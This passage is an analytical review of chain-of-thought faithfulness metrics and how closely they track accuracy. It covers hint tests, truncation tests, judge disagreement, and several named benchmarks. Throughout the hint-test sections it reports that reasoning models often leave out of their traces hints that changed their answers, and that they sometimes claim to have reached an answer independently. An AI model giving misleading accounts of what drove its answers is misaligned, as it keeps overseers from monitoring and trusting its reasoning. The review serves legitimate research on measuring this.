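|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Knows half the answers | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Knows 90% of the answers | 92.5% | 92.5% | 0.25 | 3.7 |
| Always answers A | 25% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

None of these models uses its trace, so a good measure would give them all the same score. But the normalised score is exactly four times accuracy and carries no information about the trace. The model that guesses every answer gets the highest faithfulness score on the uncorrected measure, because its answers change 75% of the time.

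The last row helps explain why the correction raised R² so sharply. Without the correction, a model that always answers A has perfect agreement but poor accuracy, and a few such models are enough to hide the relation between agreement and accuracy in the others. Dividing by *N* adjusts their scores to fit that relation.

The problem doesn't depend on random guessing. Whenever a model is right both times, its two answers agree, so agreement can't be lower than:

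accuracy with a trace + accuracy without a trace − 1

If a model is 95% accurate both with and without a reasoning trace, at least 90% of its answers must agree, so the trace can change at most 10% of them, however much the model relies on it. Lanham and colleagues' large model scored about 96% on ARC-Easy in both conditions, so at least about 92% of its answers had to agree.

### How well the example fits real models

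The example implies that agreement will equal accuracy. The figures below come from the experiments in which Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options each time, which removes the effect of any bias toward a particular letter.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | ARC-Easy | 91.6% | 91.1% | 89.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | ARC-Challenge | 77.1% | 77.0% | 75.2% |
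| Llama 2 7B | ARC-Easy | 74.7% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | ARC-Easy | 26.8% | 24.4% | 24.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | LogiQA | 42.9% | 38.9% | 52.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | AQuA | 22.8% | 38.2% | 24.4% |

The prediction is close for strong models on easy questions and for models that are guessing. It fails on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, where agreement exceeds accuracy by about 12 points, probably because the model is consistently wrong on some questions. If a model in the example always gave the same wrong answer to a share *q* of the questions, agreement would exceed accuracy by exactly *q*. The score would then differ from accuracy but still wouldn't measure the model's use of the trace.

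The AQuA results support the original idea more. The trace raises accuracy by 15 points and changes many answers, so agreement is well below accuracy with a trace. The measure can therefore detect when a trace contributes to the answer, at least on questions the model can't answer without one.

Each data point behind the R² of 0.74 is one model on one benchmark, so the figure mixes differences between models with differences between easy and hard benchmarks. It doesn't show how closely the score would follow accuracy across models on a single benchmark.

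Scores from tests that cut the trace short or add mistakes to it also track accuracy. In Lanham and colleagues' figures for the eight benchmarks, accuracy without a trace correlates −0.94 with the score for cutting traces short and −0.95 with the score for adding mistakes, so the model looks least faithful on the benchmarks where it is most accurate without one. They report that both scores have little relation to how much a trace improves accuracy. They also suggest that models may rely more on a trace when they can't do a task without one. If so, some of the correlation reflects real differences in reliance. The rest could arise because strong performance leaves few answers to change or because the model corrects the inserted mistakes.

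### Planting a hint

Hint tests ask whether a trace discloses a particular influence on the answer. They usually work like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the hint.

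Accuracy isn't part of this calculation, so a very accurate model can score anywhere from 0% to 100%. The low rates given earlier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint. They found that traces tended to be longer when they left out the hint than when they mentioned it. Two reasoning models are too few to show how the score relates to capability.

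In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Young measured faithfulness with two classifiers. One was a strict judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the trace depended on the hint. The other was a pipeline that searched for telltale phrases, then sent the remaining traces to three smaller judges.

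Several of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The table gives their total parameters, with the active ones in brackets.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Faithfulness (strict judge) | Faithfulness (pipeline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685B (37B) | 90.9% | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 196B (11B) | 87.0% | 75.3% | 96.0% |
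| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B (37B) | 86.9% | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230B (10B) | 86.8% | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117B (5.1B) | 85.0% | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 84.6% | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 79.0% | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32B | 73.3% | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 21B (3B) | 72.5% | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9B | 72.4% | 60.9% | 67.4% |
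| Seed-1.6-Flash | Undisclosed | 71.8% | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7B | 67.7% | 56.9% | 80.2% |

Young doesn't report a correlation between faithfulness and accuracy, but calculated from the table, it is 0.69 for the strict judge and 0.75 for the pipeline. With 12 models, the 95% interval for the strict judge runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so hint scores may be fairly distinct from accuracy or nearly redundant with it.

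Comparing models with similar accuracy suggests that faithfulness scores on the hint test separate from accuracy to some extent. Four models have accuracies between 71.8% and 73.3%, but their faithfulness on the strict judge ranges from 39.7% to 81.0%. Seed-1.6-Flash comes last in faithfulness on both classifiers, although it is about as accurate as Nemotron and ERNIE.

Each model's score is based on a different set of cases, because a trace counts only if the hint changed the answer. MiniMax-M2.5 has 554 such cases and Qwen3.5-27B has 1,308. Models also disclose some kinds of hint more often than others. Under the strict judge, they disclosed 79% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% of hints about an answer they had supposedly given earlier. A model swayed mostly by answer-key hints could therefore get a higher overall score without disclosing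 any one kind of hint more often.

### Size or training?

Young reports no strong relation between faithfulness and model size, with an R² of 0.07, and concludes that training method and model family matter more. Young measured size by active parameters, which reflect the computation spent on each token. The same calculation with total parameters gives an R² of 0.55 among the 11 models whose size is known. With so few models, both estimates are very uncertain, but the data don't rule out a substantial effect of size.

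The evidence that training affects faithfulness comes from comparisons between individual models, because Young didn't fit a statistical model that included training method. The newer DeepSeek and Qwen models are more faithful than their predecessors, but they are also more accurate. The larger OLMo model scores 24 points higher than the smaller one, but size could explain that at least as well as training. The best evidence comes from OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B, which both have 32 billion parameters. OLMo is less accurate but scores 25 points higher on the strict judge, though only 5 points higher on the pipeline.

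Results from other comparisons are mixed. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that at least 80% of traces from three small models omitted a hint that had changed the answer. The omission rate was still high in two larger models, but fell to 65% in one setting. Only one of the larger models was a reasoning model, so size was not the only difference.

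### Who decides that a trace mentions the hint?

The three classifiers compared in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) disagree partly because they apply different standards. On the same 10,276 traces in which a hint had changed the answer, the phrase search alone rated 74.4% faithful, the full pipeline 82.6%, and the strict judge 69.7%.

The gap was largest for hints that cited a professor. The pipeline rated 97% of those traces faithful, and the strict judge only 54%. Nearly all the disagreements were traces that only the pipeline rated faithful (883, against 2 that only the strict judge did). After correcting for chance, their agreement was 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.42 for hints about an automated grader.

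Young gives the example of a trace that notes the professor's choice of B and then says that careful analysis also leads to B. The phrase search accepts this trace because it mentions the professor, while the strict judge rejects it because it presents the professor's view as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible.

The strict reading seems better for faithfulness as this field usually defines it. In every case in the set, the model gave a different answer without the hint, so a claim to have reached answer B independently is probably misleading. The looser standard could work for monitoring that only has to detect that a hint was present.

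The choice of classifier also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 on the pipeline but seventh on the strict judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from ninth to third. The two classifiers' scores correlate 0.80 across the 12 models, but that figure depends heavily on Seed-1.6-Flash, which scores far below the rest on both. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.62, and both classifiers correlate more with accuracy (0.67 for the strict judge, 0.80 for the pipeline) than with each other. This is a poor result by Campbell and Fiske's standards, though with 11 models it could be chance.

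Such choices can change a single model's score considerably. Chen and colleagues scored DeepSeek-R1 at 39%, while Young scored it at 74.8% with the strict judge and 94.8% with the pipeline. Young attributes part of the difference from Chen and colleagues to more explicit hints and possibly to a newer version of the model. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the model and the kinds of hint are the same.

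Faithfulness scores also depend on which part of the output researchers search. A keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 88% of reasoning traces and 29% of the final answers that followed them. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found them in 93% of traces and none of the answers. Young describes this as suppression, but brevity could explain much of the gap, since a short answer leaves out most of what is in a trace.

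### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests mislabel incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation involves many influences at once, and a readable trace has to leave most of them out. They applied two other tests to traces that a hint test had labelled unfaithful.

One test replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings, more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful traces passed, and the figure reached 60% for one model. But this test is close to Lanham and colleagues' original measure and has the same weakness, because a trace fails if the model can reach the answer without it. The other test, FUR, retrains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checks whether its answer changes. For one small Llama model, at least half the traces that FUR could assess contained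 a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They drew 128 samples per question and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* samples mentions it. If *n* samples switch to the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, the probability is:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

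Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. For hints that cited a professor, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 samples. The figure barely rose with more samples for hints in the question's metadata or hints that marked an option with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava take this difference as evidence that the model's failures to mention the professor are mostly incompleteness. If mentions were random, they would expect similar growth for all three kinds of hint.

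The argument is weaker than it looks. If each sample has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 16 samples will mention it. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance across 16 samples is still below 2%. Random mentions at different rates would therefore produce one steep curve and two flat ones. Also, a person who relies on a model usually reads only one trace, and most single traces would still not mention the professor.

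Their causal mediation analysis is more convincing. It splits a hint's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the trace. In a hypothetical example, a model gives option C a probability of 10% with the original question and trace. Adding the hint but keeping the original trace raises this to 30%, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. Pairing the original question with the trace the model wrote after seeing the hint gives 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points.

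For professor hints, Zaman and Srivastava analysed only traces that didn't mention the hint, and still found indirect effects above zero for all three small models on all three benchmarks. The hint had therefore shaped the reasoning, which helped to change the answer. But an auditor couldn't tell from these traces what caused the answer, because nothing in the text reveals the professor's influence.

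The judge that detected mentions of the hint was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the traces it flagged actually mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the comparison with the other two tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

### What experts find in single traces

Comparisons across models do not show whether faithful traces are more likely to end in right answers. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled more than 1,000 traces from four models.

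| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts judged 77% of the traces with right answers to be faithful, and 48% of those with wrong answers. The correlation is 0.29, much weaker than the one in Young's comparison of models. The two figures don't contradict each other, because correlations across single traces are often lower than correlations across models, where averaging removes much of the noise.

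Even the 0.29 may partly reflect how the traces were labelled. The experts could only read the text, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness. More than half the traces they rejected had problems such as gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. These are largely failures of step validity, and they would make a wrong answer more likely whether or not the trace reflected the model's real reasoning.

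Shen and colleagues stress that accuracy and faithfulness can diverge. On AQuA, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B (88.6% vs. 75.3%) but had a slightly higher share of unfaithful traces (26% vs. 22%). This shows that the more accurate model isn't always the more faithful one, but a four-point gap between two models is weak evidence of a trade-off.

### Following information through the model

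Hint tests work only for influences that researchers have planted. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures that need no hint. They start from the idea that in faithful reasoning, information should pass from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer, without a shortcut from prompt to answer. This gives three requirements:

- **Sufficiency.** The trace should determine the answer. Jia and colleagues give the trace to a separate model and measure how uncertain that model remains about the answer.
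- **Completeness.** Once the trace is known, the prompt should add little. They block the model from looking back at the prompt when it answers, and measure how much its answer probabilities shift.
- **Necessity.** The answer should depend on the trace. They block access to the trace instead, and again measure the shift.

A second kind of measure for completeness and necessity uses gradients to estimate how strongly the answer would respond to a small change in each token. A faithful model should be sensitive mainly to the tokens in its trace.

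Jia and colleagues then checked the measures against an external criterion. For questions on which a hint changed the answer, four strong models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's traces did so 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's did so 54.3% of the time. The uncertainty measure and both gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The necessity measure that blocks the trace ranked it as less faithful, because blocking the trace changed its answers less.

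That failed measure is close to the one Lanham and colleagues used, since both compare a model's answers with and without its trace. It may have failed for a similar reason. A model that can find the answer in the prompt, including in a hint, loses little without its trace. Jia and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that the corresponding completeness measure becomes unreliable when a model is nearly certain of its answers. More capable models are likely to be certain more often, so this could be another way capability affects a faithfulness score.

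The successes are also hard to interpret. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly. The models differ in size, training and probably accuracy. The gradient measures add up sensitivity over every token in a trace, so a model could score well partly because its traces are longer. Checking the measures against hint mentions across many models of similar accuracy would be far more informative.

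### Do faithfulness scores agree with one another?

Faithfulness scores agree well when researchers use nearly the same method to obtain them. Lanham and colleagues found that cutting reasoning traces short and adding mistakes to them produced almost the same ranking of eight benchmarks. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three ways of scoring the same interventions had correlations of at least 0.67 across individual outputs. Campbell and Fiske would call this evidence of reliability because the methods are so similar.

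Agreement is much weaker between different kinds of test. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) introduces a score for whether features inside the model that match the trace also drive the answer. Across LogiQA questions, this score had a rank correlation of about 0.10 with tests that alter the text, 0.25 with FUR and 0.30 with a measure based on the model's internal circuits. The comparison covers only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and noise in the scores may have lowered the correlations.

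The paper describes these low correlations as expected, because each test measures a different aspect of faithfulness. That may be right, but if so, a developer can't use a good result on one test as evidence of faithfulness in general. The low correlations also can't show that the new score is better than the old ones, and they are weak evidence of convergent validity. In 2023, Parcalabescu and Frank compared several tests and also found large differences between them. They argued that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, and shouldn't be called tests of faithfulness.

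The choice of test can even determine whether faithfulness appears to rise or fall with ability. *The Reliance Hypothesis* reports that traces are more faithful in languages with less training text, where models usually know less. For three of its four models, faithfulness on knowledge questions had a rank correlation between −0.36 and −0.51 with the amount of text available in the language. On reasoning questions, most of the correlations were close to zero. A model that can't recall a fact may have to rely on what it writes, as Lanham and colleagues suggested. In contrast, Young's hint scores rise with accuracy across models, so a developer's claim that a stronger model is "more faithful" may reflect little more than the choice of test.

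## Do graded scores of reasoning steps separate from accuracy?

Graded scores of reasoning steps are fairly distinct from accuracy across single traces, but much less so across whole models. In one benchmark for software agents, step grades correlate with success at 0.47 across single attempts, but at about 0.93 across the averages of 20 models. Accuracy can influence such grades in three ways. The formula may include accuracy, several scores may rely on the same software to find the answer, or the grader may have the right answer and score every aspect of a correct solution more leniently.

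### How graders score a trace

One common grader is a language model that scores the trace against a rubric, which lists criteria and describes what earns each mark. Another is a contradiction classifier, a much smaller model that checks whether each sentence contradicts the one before it. A step checker, often called a process reward model, scores each step's validity separately.

These scoring methods detect different things. The invented trace with a slip at the end reads "7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 15 = 79." A good step checker should catch the error in the second step. A contradiction classifier is unlikely to flag it, because the two sentences don't contradict each other. A judge with the answer key can identify 79 as wrong before checking any steps, because the key lists 69.

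When a rubric asks whether each step contributes to the solution, the judge can only rate how important the step looks, because showing whether the answer depended on it requires an experiment.

### Scores that contain correctness

Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, tested seven models on 975 questions from four datasets. Their framework, RQEval, has six dimensions. The correlations below use 28 data points, one for each model on each dataset.

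| Dimension | What RQEval measures | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of final answers that are right | – |
| Consistency | How often three runs on a question give the same answer | 0.928 |
| Efficiency | Correctness and brevity combined | 0.917 |
| Robustness | For questions the model got right, how often it also gets reworded versions right | 0.627 |
| Stability | How similar the traces from three runs are | 0.573 |
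| Local coherence | Share of neighbouring sentence pairs without a contradiction | −0.083 |

Efficiency contains correctness by definition. For each question it is:

efficiency = 2 × correctness × brevity / (correctness + brevity)

Correctness is 1 or 0, and brevity runs from 1 for the model's shortest response to 0 for its longest. A right answer with a brevity of 0.5 scores 2 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. Because a wrong answer scores 0 at any length and a right answer scores at most 1, a model's efficiency can never exceed its accuracy.

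Dividing a model's efficiency by its accuracy gives the average efficiency of its right answers alone. Across the seven models, accuracy correlates 0.93 with efficiency but only −0.13 with this average. Phi-2, a small model with the lowest accuracy of the seven, ranks sixth on efficiency but first on this average. That ranking doesn't show that Phi-2 is concise, because RQEval scales length separately for each model, so one very long response makes that model's other responses look short.

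Robustness contains correctness less obviously. Şenol and colleagues calculate it only for questions the model first got right, so that a model can't score well by being reliably wrong. Imagine again models that always know a share *p* of four-option questions and guess the rest afresh each time. Rewording a question makes no difference to any of them, but their robustness is:

(*p* + (1 − *p*)/16) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/4)

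This is 0.25 for a model that guesses everything, 0.85 for one that knows half the answers and 0.98 for one that knows 90%. The weaker models look fragile because more of their right answers were lucky guesses, and a guess that was right once is often wrong the next time.

A partial correlation shows how much of the overlap between robustness and efficiency comes from correctness. The two correlate 0.566. With correctness held constant, this becomes:

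(0.566 − 0.627 × 0.917) / √((1 − 0.627²) × (1 − 0.917²)) = −0.009 / 0.311 = −0.029

So no correlation is left once the formula removes measured correctness. Measurement error is less of a worry here than with a capability score, because both scores are built from that same measured correctness, and the formula removes its errors too. The same calculation for robustness and stability reduces the correlation only from 0.637 to 0.44. Models whose traces vary little between runs also seem to handle rewording better than their accuracy would predict. But the 28 data points come from only seven models, so even the simple correlations are imprecise.

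### Scores that share an extracted answer

Software has to find the answer in a response before marking it. RQEval's first version accepted any response that contained the correct answer as a string of characters, so a correct answer of "D" matched the d in "drastic", and 5 matched 25. It also measured consistency by comparing whole responses, so "The answer is 30." and "5 × 6 = 30" counted as different, and models that rephrased their answers scored close to zero on consistency.

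The corrected version extracts a number, a clear yes or no, or an option letter in an expected position, and uses the extracted answers to score correctness, consistency and robustness. Şenol and colleagues report that this substantially raised the correlations among those three scores and efficiency. They consider the new results more accurate and acknowledge that their evidence for separate dimensions is now mainly local coherence. The old consistency score looked separate because it largely measured changes in wording.

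The corrected extractor, however, creates its own link between consistency and accuracy, because when it can't find an answer in a response, the response counts as wrong and both scores fall. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-70B has a consistency of 0.287. If the extractor had found a yes or a no in all three responses to each question, at least two would always match, so at least one of the three pairs would agree and the score couldn't fall below 0.333. It must therefore have found no usable answer in some of the responses. Şenol and colleagues attribute the low score to the model changing its judgement between runs, which may also have happened. Missing answers would also help explain why the model's accuracy is only 0.368, when flipping a coin would give 0.5.

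Consistency and accuracy would overlap somewhat even with a perfect extractor, because two runs that are both right must agree. The same is true in the test of whether a trace changes the answer. The correlation of 0.928 therefore reflects a mix of this built-in overlap, extraction failures and any real tendency of accurate models to be consistent.

Because of this overlap, people who use RQEval to choose a model get nearly the same ranking whichever weights they use. RQEval offers seven sets of weights for different uses, including medical triage and legal compliance, and six of them rank the models identically. The set for small devices, which puts half the weight on efficiency, differs only in swapping the order within two pairs of models whose scores are almost equal.

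### Is local coherence a separate property?

Şenol and colleagues describe local coherence as their clearest separate dimension. Its correlation with correctness is −0.083, with a 95% interval from −0.435 to 0.291. The interval rules out a strong correlation, but not a moderate negative one.

The figure also mixes differences between models with differences between datasets. Across the overall scores of the seven models, the correlation is −0.51, though with so few models the interval runs from about −0.91 to 0.40. Within each dataset, it is 0.05 on grade-school mathematics, −0.45 on MMLU, −0.61 on StrategyQA and −0.08 on questions that Şenol and colleagues wrote themselves. More accurate models may therefore have slightly lower coherence scores. One possible reason is that a model contradicts its previous sentence when it writes "wait, that's wrong" and corrects itself.

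A low correlation could also mean that the score doesn't measure a stable property of a model. If it did, models with coherent traces on one dataset would tend to have coherent traces on the others. Across the six pairs of datasets, the average correlation between models' coherence scores is 0.16. The average for accuracy is only slightly higher, at 0.31, so seven models may be too few for this check. Şenol and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which scores from this kind of classifier correlated at most 0.453 with human judgements.

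Short answers also pose a problem, because a one-sentence response has no neighbouring sentence to contradict and so gets a perfect coherence score. Phi-2 has the highest coherence of the seven models and the lowest accuracy. On StrategyQA, where "Yes." is a complete response, its coherence is 0.974. Şenol and colleagues warn that a high score means only that the classifier found no local contradiction, and they suggest adjusting for length in future versions. Without a comparison of traces of similar length, brevity explains Phi-2's high coherence at least as well as good reasoning does.

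### Judges who know the answer

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than seemed plausible. An officer who thought well of a man apparently rated him higher on everything, an effect Thorndike called a halo. A judge that knows a solution is correct may likewise give it higher marks for logic, clarity and completeness.

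Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, had GPT-4o-mini grade traces from nine open models on six benchmarks. The judge saw the question, the whole response and the right answer. It gave marks from 1 to 5 for four qualities:

- faithfulness, which in this rubric means internal consistency without hidden shortcuts
- coherence, or how smoothly one step leads to the next
- utility, or whether each step is correct and helps to solve the problem
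- factuality, or whether the claims are true and fit the problem

The faithfulness, coherence and utility scores rank the models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 between them. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gives almost the same order as using all four scores (rank correlation 0.994). Factuality is more distinct, and its rank correlations with the other three are 0.35 to 0.61.

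Besides a halo, the explanation may also be that one fault can lower several scores. In one trace, Phi-4-Reasoning correctly divides 249 pages by 3 days to get 83, then repeats its final answer for about 8,600 characters. The judge gave the trace 5 for factuality, but the failure to stop reduced its scores to 2 for faithfulness, 1 for utility and 1 for coherence. The rubric makes this more likely, since unjustified leaps count against faithfulness and missing connecting logic counts against coherence.

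Pathak and colleagues checked the judge against ten people who graded 500 traces. The judge's marks and the people's had a rank correlation of 0.73 and were within one point of each other 78% of the time. Two graders choosing marks at random on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time. The people also saw the right answer, so their agreement with the judge can't rule out that both gave reasoning higher marks when the final answer was correct.

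Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (*Brittlebench*, 2026) tried harder to keep correctness out of the grade. They removed the final answer from each of Claude Opus 4.5's traces and told the judge, GPT-5, to ignore whether the model had been right. But the judge could often have worked this out, because it was given the right answer and a trace often makes its conclusion obvious before the last line. The marks for logical coherence, completeness, clarity and justification all correlated at 0.9 or more, so they used only the overall mark. Differences in capability between models can't explain these correlations, because every trace came from the same model.

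The overall mark was higher when the answer was right. Ten extra points on the 100-point scale went with about 11 percentage points more accuracy. Romanou and colleagues count this as face validity, meaning the score behaves as a reader would expect. We would see the same pattern if good reasoning leads to right answers or if knowing the right answer raises the mark. They also added typos and stray spaces to the questions and removed some words. This lowered the marks by about two points and accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, so it didn't separate the two measures.

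### Does the judge rank models differently?

The Filtered Reasoning Score averages the judge's marks over the 10% of traces in which a model was most confident. Pathak and colleagues measure confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the least likely tokens in the trace. They argue that high-confidence traces matter most because deployed systems often select the answer the model is most confident in.

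The reported changes in rank are large. Qwen2.5-7B drops from first on accuracy to seventh on the new score, and DS-R1-1.5B, a small DeepSeek model, rises from eighth to second. However, the usual accuracy figure comes from a separate set of answers. The middle column below gives accuracy on the confident traces.

| Model | Usual accuracy | Accuracy on confident traces | Filtered Reasoning Score |
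|---|---|---|---|
| DS-R1-7B | 68.2% | 77.1% | 88.5 |
| DS-R1-1.5B | 42.9% | 70.2% | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.8% | 68.0% | 76.3 |
| Phi-4 | 62.5% | 51.2% | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 56.4% | 49.8% | 73.8 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9% | 79.3% | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 64.5% | 68.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 59.3% | 64.6% | 63.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 24.8% | 15.1% | 26.3 |

On the confident traces, DS-R1-1.5B already ranks third and Qwen2.5-7B sixth by accuracy alone. Most of the reversal therefore comes from which traces Pathak and colleagues selected, and little from grading the reasoning.

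Across the nine models, the score correlates 0.84 with accuracy on the confident traces, but the correlation falls to 0.27 without Gemma-7B, by far the weakest model. Among the other eight, the judge's scores seem to reflect something besides correctness. The judge scored Phi-4's confident traces higher than LLaMA's, although fewer of Phi-4's were right. Phi-4-Reasoning has the highest accuracy on these traces but ranks sixth on the score, because so many of its traces end in the kind of repetition that followed the 83 pages.

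Errors in the accuracy figures may account for some of this separation. In the run used for the "usual accuracy" column, DS-R1-1.5B scored 11% on the algebra benchmark AQuA, where guessing among the five options would give about 20%. It scored 42% in another run. The 11% is so far below chance that it suggests the software often found no answer to mark. If the software marks a response wrong for this reason but a judge scores its reasoning highly, the judge's scores look more independent of accuracy than they are.

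Pathak and colleagues also point out that in 28 of 34 pairs of models whose accuracy is within five percentage points, the reasoning scores differ by more than the accuracy does. This is weak evidence because they picked pairs with small accuracy gaps, and almost any other score with a reasonable spread, even a random one, would show a larger gap.

A step checker run on the four mathematics benchmarks provides better evidence. Its scores for the last step of the confident traces had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the Filtered Reasoning Score. This agreement between two quite different graders is a form of convergent validity, though both scores may still reflect accuracy. On the full set of traces, the step checker ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first because each sentence the model repeats is valid on its own.

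### Single attempts and model averages

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, graded agents on 320 tasks that involve tools such as email and calendars. One grader marks the outcome. Another, Claude Opus 4.8, marks every turn the agent takes:

turn score = goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × verification)

The process score is the average over all turns, and its formula doesn't include success. Knowledge of the right answer can still affect the score, because a language model wrote most of the rubrics using a reference solution.

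Across 13,641 attempts, the four marks correlate with one another at between 0.49 and 0.67, well below the 0.9 that other judges produced. This may be because the rubrics are unusually concrete, with about 39 items per task, each tied to behaviour a grader can observe. But the tasks and the judge also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that concrete rubrics prevent a halo effect.

Across single attempts, the process score correlates 0.466 with success, so 78% of the variation in one is unexplained by the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that process quality is an independent signal. That is reasonable for single attempts, although some of the unexplained variation is noise. But across the averages of the 20 models they tested on text-only tasks, the process score and the task score correlate about 0.93, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.97. Luck affects single attempts but mostly averages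 out over hundreds of them. A developer could use the process score to find which of an agent's successes had a poor process, but a buyer comparing average scores would learn little from it beyond what the task scores already show.

Wu and colleagues' strongest evidence that process scores separate from accuracy comes from training. They collected about 20,000 attempts by strong models and trained three smaller models on 5,000 successful ones, chosen either at random or for high process scores. All three models did better when trained on the high-scoring attempts. The smallest averaged a task score of 0.410 instead of 0.326, and the largest 0.637 instead of 0.551. Every training example was a success, so success alone can't explain the difference. But the highest-scoring attempts may have come from stronger models or clearer tasks.

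### When is a correlation with accuracy good news?

In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang (2026) justify their metric mainly by its link with accuracy, whereas such a link was a supporting detail in *Brittlebench*. A small classifier labels each sentence of a trace by its role in an argument, such as a claim, evidence, or a warrant (the link between evidence and claim). It also labels hedges and remarks in which the model monitors its own progress. The score combines how well-formed the sentences are with how well they follow one another. A move from evidence to a claim counts as good, and a move from self-monitoring to a hedge counts as bad.

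Suppose a trace has an average sentence score of 0.6 and ten moves between sentences, five of them good and one bad:

flow = ½ × ((5 − 1)/10 + 1) = 0.7

TRACE = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63

TRACE's classifier never sees the right answer, so knowing it can't bias the classifier's judgments, and the formula doesn't include correctness. Even so, TRACE has a correlation of 0.741 with accuracy across 273 combinations of seven models and 39 benchmarks. Some of this correlation may come from how Kim and Yang designed the metric. They chose their lists of good and bad moves by testing different versions, and if they kept the version that followed accuracy best, the correlation would be too high.

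Whether a correlation of 0.741 with accuracy is good depends on what TRACE is for. If it is meant to stand in for accuracy where no answer key exists, then comparing the two where a key does exist is the right test, and a higher correlation is better. If it is meant to measure something accuracy doesn't, then accuracy already explains 55% of its variation. Only the other 45% could reflect something else, and some of that is error. Kim and Yang intend TRACE for both uses. They motivate it by the lack of answer keys for open-ended questions, and also call it a complementary metric.

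TRACE has mixed results as a stand-in for accuracy. Within each model, its scores correlate with accuracy at 0.78 to 0.91 across benchmarks. This suggests that TRACE mainly reflects how hard the questions are, since a model that struggles with a question probably hedges more and gets it wrong more often. When we average each model's results over all the benchmarks, the correlation across the seven models is about 0.5, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.9. DeepSeek-R1, for example, ranks second on accuracy but fifth on TRACE.

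Kim and Yang also tested TRACE on open-ended questions, by predicting that a GPT-4.1 judge would prefer whichever of two models' responses had the higher TRACE score. The predictions were right 64% of the time for mathematics, 56% for coding and 50% for creative writing, which is no better than chance. The correlation of 0.741 is therefore weak evidence of how TRACE performs on questions that have no answer key.

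There is better evidence that TRACE adds something to an accuracy reward when used in training. Kim and Yang trained a small DeepSeek model with rewards for right answers and for length, and it reached 77.9% on grade-school mathematics. With TRACE added to the reward, it reached 84.7%. On science questions the gain was smaller, from 57.9% to 59.9%. A score that duplicated the accuracy reward probably wouldn't have helped this much. However, these gains were in accuracy, and the results don't show that the traces became more useful to a reader.

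### Right answers from flawed steps

If a trace starts from correct facts and every step is valid, it can't end in a wrong answer, so every trace with a wrong answer contains a flaw. When a grader passes or fails whole traces for validity, its verdict can differ from accuracy only when a right answer rests on flawed steps.

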